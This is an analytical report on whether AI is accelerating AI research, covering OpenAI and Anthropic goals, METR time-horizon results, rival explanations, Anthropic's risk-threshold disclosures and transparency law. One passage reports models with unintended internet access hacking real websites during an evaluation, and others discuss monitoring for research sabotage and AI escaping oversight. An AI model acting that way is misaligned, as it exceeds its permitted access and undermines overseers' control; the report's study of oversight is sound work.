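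The scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, reaches a similar result by a different route. Its fictional company deliberately concentrates on AIs that speed up AI research, so their research skills improve faster than their other skills. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes automating AI research as the stated aim of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's own account is more guarded. The company reports that it is handing a growing share of AI development to AI, but adds that fully automated development is not inevitable and that the world should have the option of slowing down.

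A company that is trying to build an automated researcher will create practice tasks and tests for it even if no employee ever complains about the product, so the effect of staff feedback is harder to see.

### Where the goals stand

In autumn 2025 OpenAI set out to build an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026 it announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. Such an intern carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The automated researcher would still work under human supervision, to make models more capable and keep them under control.

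OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay at about the same time on the dangers of faster progress. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Pachocki called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. OpenAI is still pursuing the 2028 goal, though it says that the benefits of automated research don't by themselves justify rapid self-improvement.

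The intern is not very reliable. Udinmwen reports that in figures OpenAI published in November, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. An agent can meet OpenAI's definition of an intern by sometimes finishing a job of several days, and still fail more than half of these shorter tasks.

The forecasters behind *AI 2027* think the larger goal is close. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when AI will reach the level of a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point where a company would rather have only AIs doing its research than only the best human researchers. All of the forecasters now expect this in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave a 50% chance that it would happen before 2029.

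They made the change mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had about doubled, mostly due to AI. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of so much AI-driven acceleration by November. Their methods give dates from February 2027 (fitting that model to METR's estimate) to mid-2028 (extending the trend in researchers' self-reported uplift). Most of these methods assume the recent acceleration will continue, so the forecast depends on how well METR interpreted evidence that outsiders can't see.

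### Training code that runs 52 times as fast

Anthropic's best evidence that Claude is getting better at AI work is a test in which Claude speeds up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again, and the code has to keep passing the same correctness checks. The speedup Claude achieved rose from about 3 times to about 52 times in eleven months.

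If the original code took an hour to run, these results would look like this:

| Who rewrote the code | Speed-up | New running time | Successive 1.5-fold improvements needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 3 | 20 minutes | 2.7 |
| A skilled person, after four to eight hours | 4 | 15 minutes | 3.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 52 | 69 seconds | 9.7 |

The last column shows why the multiple is so large. Separate improvements multiply, so ten changes that each make the code 1.5 times faster together make it 58 times faster. By this count, Mythos Preview found between three and four times as many improvements as Opus 4, which is a big advance but a smaller one than the rise in the multiple from 3 to 52 suggests.

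Anthropic warns against reading the multiple as a speed-up of real training. It considers comparisons between models, and between a model and a person on the same task, more informative. The comparison with a person still favours Claude a little, because a person given a month instead of a day would probably reach a multiple well above 4.

The test shows that Claude got much better at one part of AI developers' work. To show that it improved more at this than at other things, Anthropic would need a similar test from a field its staff know little about. For instance, it could ask each model to speed up a slow program that predicts river floods. If those speed-ups had grown just as fast, Claude would have become good at making programs faster in general, and its makers' familiarity with training code would have had little to do with it.

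According to OpenAI's usage figures, its researchers' use of coding agents grew faster in 2026 than use by its other teams. Those teams had the same employer and generous access to the same tools, so the difference suggests that agents became useful for research more quickly than for other office work. But researchers would probably have used agents more anyway, because they can always start another experiment, while a company lawyer has a limited number of contracts to check.

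### What METR found in November

METR tests public models on tasks that matter for AI research. It published its latest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve to each agent's results that predicts its chance of success from the expert's time. An agent with a four-hour horizon at 50% should succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert four hours, however long the agent itself takes.

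On the original tasks, the time horizon of the best models had been doubling every four months. The November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

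Models' failure at designing evaluations counts against the argument about staff feedback. AI developers often design evaluations and can recognise bad ones, and a model that did this well would save them a lot of work. If insiders' feedback were enough to improve a skill quickly, models should have improved at this one. However, METR's staff may have high standards, and the score of zero would be easier to interpret alongside the share of human proposals they find useful. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more creative tests, wasn't surprised by the models' failures on open-ended tasks and said that a fuller understanding would need much more work.

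OpenAI's own figures are just as uneven within AI research. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. Staff at an AI company do both kinds of work every day. Improvements to inference also bring the fastest financial return, because they cut the cost of every answer the company sells. The coding tasks may just be much harder than the checks, in which case difficulty explains the results better than whether AI developers do that kind of work themselves.

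### Insiders' real work is harder than the benchmarks

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons on benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google have published about agents doing real work for their own staff. He estimates from benchmark scores that the best models of 1 September should succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. The horizon is about 12 minutes in OpenAI's estimate for its own work and about 9 minutes in Google's, which are 133 and 177 times shorter.

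Part of the difference arises because the best model on the benchmarks was not the one used for the work. When Naam compares both horizons for the same models, the benchmark horizon is still 33 times as long as the real one at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. He also finds that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend or the original *AI 2027* scenario would predict.

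Naam blames the way researchers build benchmarks. They need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, which excludes most of the messiness of ordinary work. Critics have suggested to him that some of the tasks in the companies' data were impossible, and that Anthropic, which has published much less, may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Impossible tasks could lower the 80% horizon substantially. If one task in ten had no solution, an agent would have to complete 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall.

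Even if the true gap is several times smaller, a year or more of heavy use by experts has not made agents reliable at the experts' own jobs. The loop may still favour AI research, because agents may do even worse at the real work of lawyers or accountants. Nobody has published the same measurement for a law or accounting firm. It would let us compare messy work in two professions instead of comparing messy work with tidy tests.

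### Mathematics and freelance work

Few people at AI companies prove theorems for their work, but models have improved at least as much in mathematics as in coding. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The result, presented in OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, also settles two other central conjectures of analysis. Such fast progress in mathematics suggests that progress doesn't depend mainly on developers noticing failures in their own work.

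Mathematics is an imperfect counterexample. Epoch AI notes that the three measures on which it found faster progress are concentrated in programming and mathematics, and that developers have explicitly targeted both. So some people at these companies were working hard on mathematics, even if most of their colleagues had no use for it. Epoch also warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

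Epoch's fourth measure, WeirdML V2, fits the argument less well. It showed no speed-up, even though its tasks are machine learning problems, which are in the developers' own field, and a computer can score them. The test's unusual conditions may partly explain this. Epoch also points out that the test has only about a year of results from before reasoning models arrived, so Epoch could easily have missed a change.

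Comparing Anthropic's capability index with Epoch's can't show whether Anthropic's models have improved faster in coding than in mathematics. On Anthropic's index, Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two, while outsiders estimated that it was on the existing trend on Epoch's. Todd guesses that Anthropic's index gives more weight to coding and agents' work, while progress at the top of Epoch's depends more on mathematics, which would suggest that Anthropic's models had jumped ahead only in coding. But as a reader of Todd's post pointed out, the outsiders had no separate results and had converted Anthropic's own scores to Epoch's scale.

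The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests agents on real, paid freelance projects in other trades, such as architecture and video animation. People judge whether each result is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent at the time met this standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 met it on 41.3%, according to Anthropic's launch post for the model. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

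Converting percentages into odds, the number of successes for each failure, makes it easier to compare this rise with progress on insiders' work. Rises from 2% to 4% and from 50% to 67% both double the odds, although the first is 2 percentage points and the second is 17.

| Work | Period | Success rate | Growth in odds | Growth in odds per six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance projects | October 2025 to November 2026 | 2.5% to 41.3% | 27-fold | About 5-fold |
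| Anthropic staff's most open-ended Claude Code sessions | Six months to May 2026 | About 26% to 76% | 9-fold | 9-fold |

By this measure, agents improved somewhat faster on the work of Anthropic's staff, but the difference is too small to support a firm conclusion. The two sets of results cover different periods, Claude judged the staff's sessions while people judged the freelance projects, and the staff could change which tasks they gave to Claude. The odds of success may also rise faster on one set of tasks than the other even when a model's underlying ability grows equally in both.

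The freelance projects show that fast progress isn't confined to AI work. Staff feedback may still have contributed, because an agent often makes an animation or a floor plan by writing code and using software tools. Whatever made agents better at finishing long jobs for Anthropic's engineers probably helped with these projects too.

### What else could explain the pattern?

The most obvious alternative explanation is automatic checking. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can score each attempt instantly. A program can run a test or time a script, and in mathematics, the proof language Lean lets a computer check every step. OpenAI had a Lean version of its proof of the local smoothing conjecture a day after its models found the proof. The choice of a research direction is much harder to score, because it may take months to see whether the choice was good, and people may still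 disagree.

Staff feedback predicts that models improve fastest on work insiders do, whether or not a computer can check it. Automatic checking predicts fast progress on anything a computer can check, whoever does it. The evidence so far can be sorted by both:

| | A computer can check the answer | The answer needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers' daily work | Speeding up training code: from 3 to 52 times in 11 months | Choosing a better next step than a researcher who had gone wrong: from 51% to 64% in 5 months. Designing evaluations: none useful |
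| Work that few of them do | Research mathematics: proofs of famous conjectures | Scoring philosophical arguments: worse than people. Freelance projects: from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months |

The comparison is rough because these results use different scales, but it favours automatic checking as the explanation. Tasks done by AI developers and tasks done by outsiders both show very strong results where a computer can check the answer, and the developers' tasks that require judgement show some of the weakest. Freelance projects are the exception, since people have to judge them and few AI developers do such work.

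Staff feedback and automatic checking can also work together. A program can score a model's attempt at a task, but someone first has to choose which tasks to train on, and AI developers will naturally think of their own. The flood program, chip layout and train timetabling would all be good tests of this, because a computer can check them as easily as training code. If models improved much faster on AI companies' own checkable tasks than on equally checkable tasks from fields that nobody at those companies works in, automatic checking alone couldn't be the reason.

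Another explanation is that models learned to program from the enormous amount of code on the internet, before anyone at an AI company used them for serious work. If so, they should do best in common programming languages and on familiar kinds of program, and worse on code that companies keep secret. If staff feedback is the cause, they should instead do better on the secret code inside AI companies, since that is what the staff work on. The high failure rate on OpenAI's inference tasks fits the data explanation, although those tasks may also be harder.

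OpenAI could separate the two explanations by testing its models on public and private inference code that engineers who know both judge to be equally difficult. Plentiful code is a poor explanation for the recent speed-up because the code already existed in 2023, but it better explains why coding had a head start.

Customers also want coding agents. Todd estimates that Claude Code can do an hour's coding task for about $0.30, when a person would charge $30. With savings like that, an AI developer would invest heavily in coding even if its own engineers wrote everything by hand. If customer demand drives investment, models should improve at whatever many people will pay for, including spreadsheets, presentations and legal documents. Developers should put much less effort into jobs such as diagnosing a training run on thousands of chips, which hardly any customers need to do.

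The improvement on paid freelance projects fits customer demand well. The 79% success rate on training-run checks fits staff feedback better, but it is a single measurement, and diagnosing a training run also resembles the ordinary work of running large computer systems. To separate these explanations, a developer could compare how much its models improve on tasks that customers pay for but staff never do with how much they improve on tasks that staff do but customers never ask for. The two groups of tasks would need to be equally hard and equally easy to check.

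Comparing whole companies might be easier. Suppose one developer trains on code and sells to programmers as other developers do, but its staff rarely use its models, perhaps because they prefer a competitor's coding agent. If its models are as strong in AI engineering, relative to their other skills, as the leading models are, then staff feedback probably doesn't explain the leading models' strength there. The comparison only works if the company didn't train its models on the leaders' outputs, because a model that learns from Claude's answers may also pick up strengths that Anthropic's staff helped to create.

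### How long could a lead in AI research last?

Even if models pull ahead in AI research, their other skills might catch up quickly. Some participants in Toner and colleagues' workshop thought it was self-evident that an AI able to do AI research well would succeed at many other tasks. Others thought such an AI would fall far short on those tasks unless developers made costly efforts to collect data and adapt it to each new field.

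They disagreed largely about sample efficiency, which is how little data a system needs to learn a new task, and about how far a field depends on experiments that each build on the last. If automated research produced a model that could learn bookkeeping from a few dozen examples, the shortage of data from accounting firms would hardly matter. An AI that is speeding up a program can try hundreds of versions in a day, but a drug researcher has to wait for cells to grow before choosing the next experiment. Better reasoning can reduce the number of experiments without removing the wait. Simulations and automated laboratories shorten the wait in some fields, but it isn't clear how many.

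Lifland and colleagues expect any lead that AI research has over other office work to be fairly short. They put a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If the more optimistic of them are right, other office jobs would trail AI research by about a year at most. AI's rapid improvement on freelance projects makes a short lead more plausible for work that people do on computers. It is much weaker evidence about laboratories, factories and hospitals, where developers have less data and each trial takes longer.

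## What can people outside the companies see of this?

Outsiders can test a model only after its developer releases it. By then the company's staff may have been using it for months, and some models are never released. Outsiders learn what happens before a release mainly from the companies' own documents, which leave out much of the most informative data for commercial reasons.

### Models that only staff can use

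Anthropic's researchers were using Claude Mythos Preview by March 2026, when the company polled them about it. Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations in April. It released Claude Fable 5, the first model of the same class for general use, on 9 June, at least ten weeks after its staff had started using Mythos Preview. Anthropic also released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May, and concluded in its *System Card* (2026) that the model did not go beyond the most capable one the company already had. Anyone who judged Anthropic's progress that week by its newest public model would have underestimated it.

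In August Anthropic disclosed an internal model it calls Model 2, which it doesn't plan to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company was not slowing development more broadly.

Model 2 seems to be better at research than its general scores suggest. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, that it scored only 1.5 points above Claude Mythos 5 on Anthropic's capability index, about a month's progress. But on a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic didn't bother to give it many general skills because it was meant for internal work. If so, Anthropic chose to make this model unusually good at AI research, regardless of how much staff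 feedback contributed.

Anthropic publishes a system card with each model it releases and a risk report every three to six months, so a model that stays inside the company appears only in the risk reports. The August report came out six months after the previous one and described the situation on 15 July, 30 days before publication. If the best models' time horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will almost triple between two reports six months apart.

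Companies could make the delay visible by publishing the date most of their staff got each model. METR used those dates at Anthropic to put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones, according to a consultant's account of the assessment, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

Companies also can't disclose what they haven't noticed. Mowshowitz points to an evaluation in which Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, including three incidents in which they hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

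### What counts as a dramatic speed-up?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing the risks of its models, contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra summarises the version in force since July 2026. Anthropic meets the threshold when two things are true:

1. It observes or expects that its models' overall capabilities are improving twice as fast as the fastest rate they sustained before AI contributed much to AI research.
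2. The speed-up is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

The threshold is an early warning, so a company can cross it while the risk of catastrophe is still low. It also doesn't require AI to replace any researchers. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's February report for overlooking that AI might greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

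METR later estimated that Anthropic's scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but this doesn't settle whether Anthropic met the threshold. METR compared recent progress with the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much. If that rate was 20% above the average, the 1.9 would fall to about 1.6.

The condition about causes is also open to interpretation. If AI produced 80% of the acceleration, as METR guesses, progress without it would still have been about 1.2 times the old rate. If it produced 44%, as Tadepalli calculates, progress would have been about 1.5 times the old rate. AI is a plausible cause in both cases, but it hasn't doubled the pace by itself. Brinsa adds that Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI, and that one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest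 factor.

### What Anthropic told the public and what it told METR

The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), released in August, says that AI has sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic thought the threshold had not yet been met, but was less confident of this than before.

METR read a private version of the same report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But the company also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

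The public wording was accurate, and Anthropic admitted to being less sure. But "not yet by a factor of 2" could mean 1.2 or 1.97, and a government deciding whether to prepare for much faster progress would want to know which. Anthropic could have given its central estimate in one sentence without revealing anything about its methods.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The public learned of this possibility on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date Anthropic's report described.

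That same week, Anthropic wrote in the papers for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Cotra reports. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold. It based this on the progress it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

The policy covers both observed and expected progress, so Anthropic could declare the threshold met without saying its August statement had been wrong. Cotra, who had read only the public version of METR's assessment, thought the threshold had already been crossed. Outsiders can't tell whether she is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the relevant evidence.

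Anthropic deserves some credit for the announcement. In his commentary on the August report, Mowshowitz predicted that if a leading developer technically crossed one of its thresholds in a way that seemed harmless, it would change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. Five days after METR's review, Anthropic instead said publicly that it had crossed this one.

### Fourteen possible measures

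Regularly published figures would make outsiders less dependent on how a company words its reports. Chan and colleagues propose fourteen measures of how much AI research is automated, how fast AI is progressing and how well people oversee the work. They are especially concerned with the "oversight gap", the difference between the oversight the research needs and what it gets. Automation can narrow this gap by giving researchers more time to check results, or widen it by producing more work than they can check.

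Companies already publish some of these measures, though often only in part:

| Proposed measure | What companies publish |
|---|---|
| AI's scores on AI research tasks | OpenAI and Anthropic publish some |
| Trials that compare AI, people and mixed teams | Anthropic compared nine agents with two researchers, but not in a randomised trial |
| How often oversight catches a model that testers have told to sabotage research | Anthropic publishes some tests of its monitoring |
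| Tests for behaviour the developer doesn't want, such as deception | Several companies, in system cards |
| How much less compute a given level of performance needs each year | Anthropic redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, which are closely related |
| Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | Anthropic publishes some |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Apparently nothing |
| How researchers divide their time | OpenAI publishes agents' running time, but not what people do |
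| Share of AI-produced work with defects, by level of oversight | Anthropic estimated how many past bugs its automated reviewer would have caught |
| Number and severity of AI's attempts to subvert research | Companies describe some incidents, but give no regular rate |
| Number of researchers and the spread of their performance | Apparently nothing, though METR saw Anthropic's headcount |
| How compute is divided between activities | Anthropic published a snapshot in September 2026 |
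| Compute as a share of research spending | Epoch AI's estimates give outsiders a rough idea |
| What AI may do with and without human approval | Anthropic has described some of its rules for code |

Anthropic's September figures come closest to a regular report of this kind. Anthropic chose to measure how much of its AI research and development AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates compute. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the result for the first measure. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027. He couldn't have made this forecast without the data, though it depends heavily on what Anthropic counts as leading.

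OpenAI published its own account of agent use in the same month. It argued that openness about specific risks and incidents isn't enough, and that the public also needs to understand how the most capable systems drive research inside companies.

The largest gaps in the table concern people's control over the work. An outsider can find out how long OpenAI's agents run each day, but not how often AI helps to decide which model to train next, or how many serious mistakes get past human review. Chan and colleagues would be particularly worried if AI took a larger part in high-stakes decisions while defects in its work increased. Companies have little incentive to publish figures that might reveal this. The paper similarly argues that companies will probably share strong capability test results to attract customers and staff but may leave out weak ones.

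### What the law requires

Three sets of government rules bear on internal use, but none of them would have given the public Anthropic's August estimate.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, deals with internal use most directly. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have trained a very large model and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks, normally every three months, but the public can't see these summaries.

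SB 53 also requires a public report on each new model, but only when the developer makes the model available to others, so a model like Model 2 would not need one. The law defines catastrophic risk by its possible harm, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A company whose research has doubled in speed therefore does not have to report the speedup unless it concludes that the speedup creates such a risk.

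Companies can sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories assess serious risks throughout a model's life and send the EU's AI Office a safety report before they put the model on the European market. The AI Act mostly regulates models that reach the market. One of its explanatory recitals excludes models that a company uses purely for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others, as long as the use doesn't affect people's rights. Writing most of the code for a company's next product might well count as essential, so the exclusion may not cover a model used that way.

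The US federal testing framework follows from an executive order of June 2026. Lawfare's October analysis of the order describes a voluntary arrangement that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. This access doesn't extend to earlier internal use, which can last weeks or months, or to models that are never released. The framework may have other terms that cover these cases, but The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

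### Could regulators or auditors see the evidence in confidence?

Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In one risk report, Anthropic also cites the danger of misuse as a reason for redactions, and says it removes commercially sensitive details when the public benefit doesn't justify revealing them. It asks the reviewers who see the full text whether the redactions are appropriate.

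A training method that doubles one company's pace could double everyone's, which is a good reason to keep it secret, even for someone who doesn't care about Anthropic's profits. This concern is a much weaker reason to withhold results. Anthropic let METR publish an estimate of about two in November, so it evidently didn't consider such a number too dangerous to reveal.

For data that would help competitors, Chan and colleagues recommend that companies report confidentially to governments, which could then publish totals for the whole industry. They suggest starting with AI's role in high-stakes decisions, AI attempts to subvert research, how compute is divided, and the share of spending that goes to compute.

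Anthropic already gives outside evaluators some confidential access, but the terms have varied. It gave Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes only its internal risk report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and it could veto publication, although it made no redactions. METR got much more data for its assessment of Anthropic's research speed, though according to Brinsa it neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic now plans to have evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

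All of this depends on Anthropic's consent. Mowshowitz notes that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects members of its board, can request an outside review of the risk report but had not done so for the August one. He also supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company, which would give lawmakers the unredacted assessment whether or not Anthropic agreed.

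In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that confidential checks are enough. Financial auditors can apply settled standards, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. AI companies also don't make standard, precise safety claims that an auditor could simply confirm or reject. Evaluators therefore have to rely on judgement, and other researchers can't correct or learn from that judgement unless they see the evidence.

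The dispute over research compute supports her argument. METR may have seen data that resolve Tadepalli's objection, or it may have overlooked the issue. Tadepalli can't find out which, and a regulator who received only METR's conclusion would not have known to ask about the issue.
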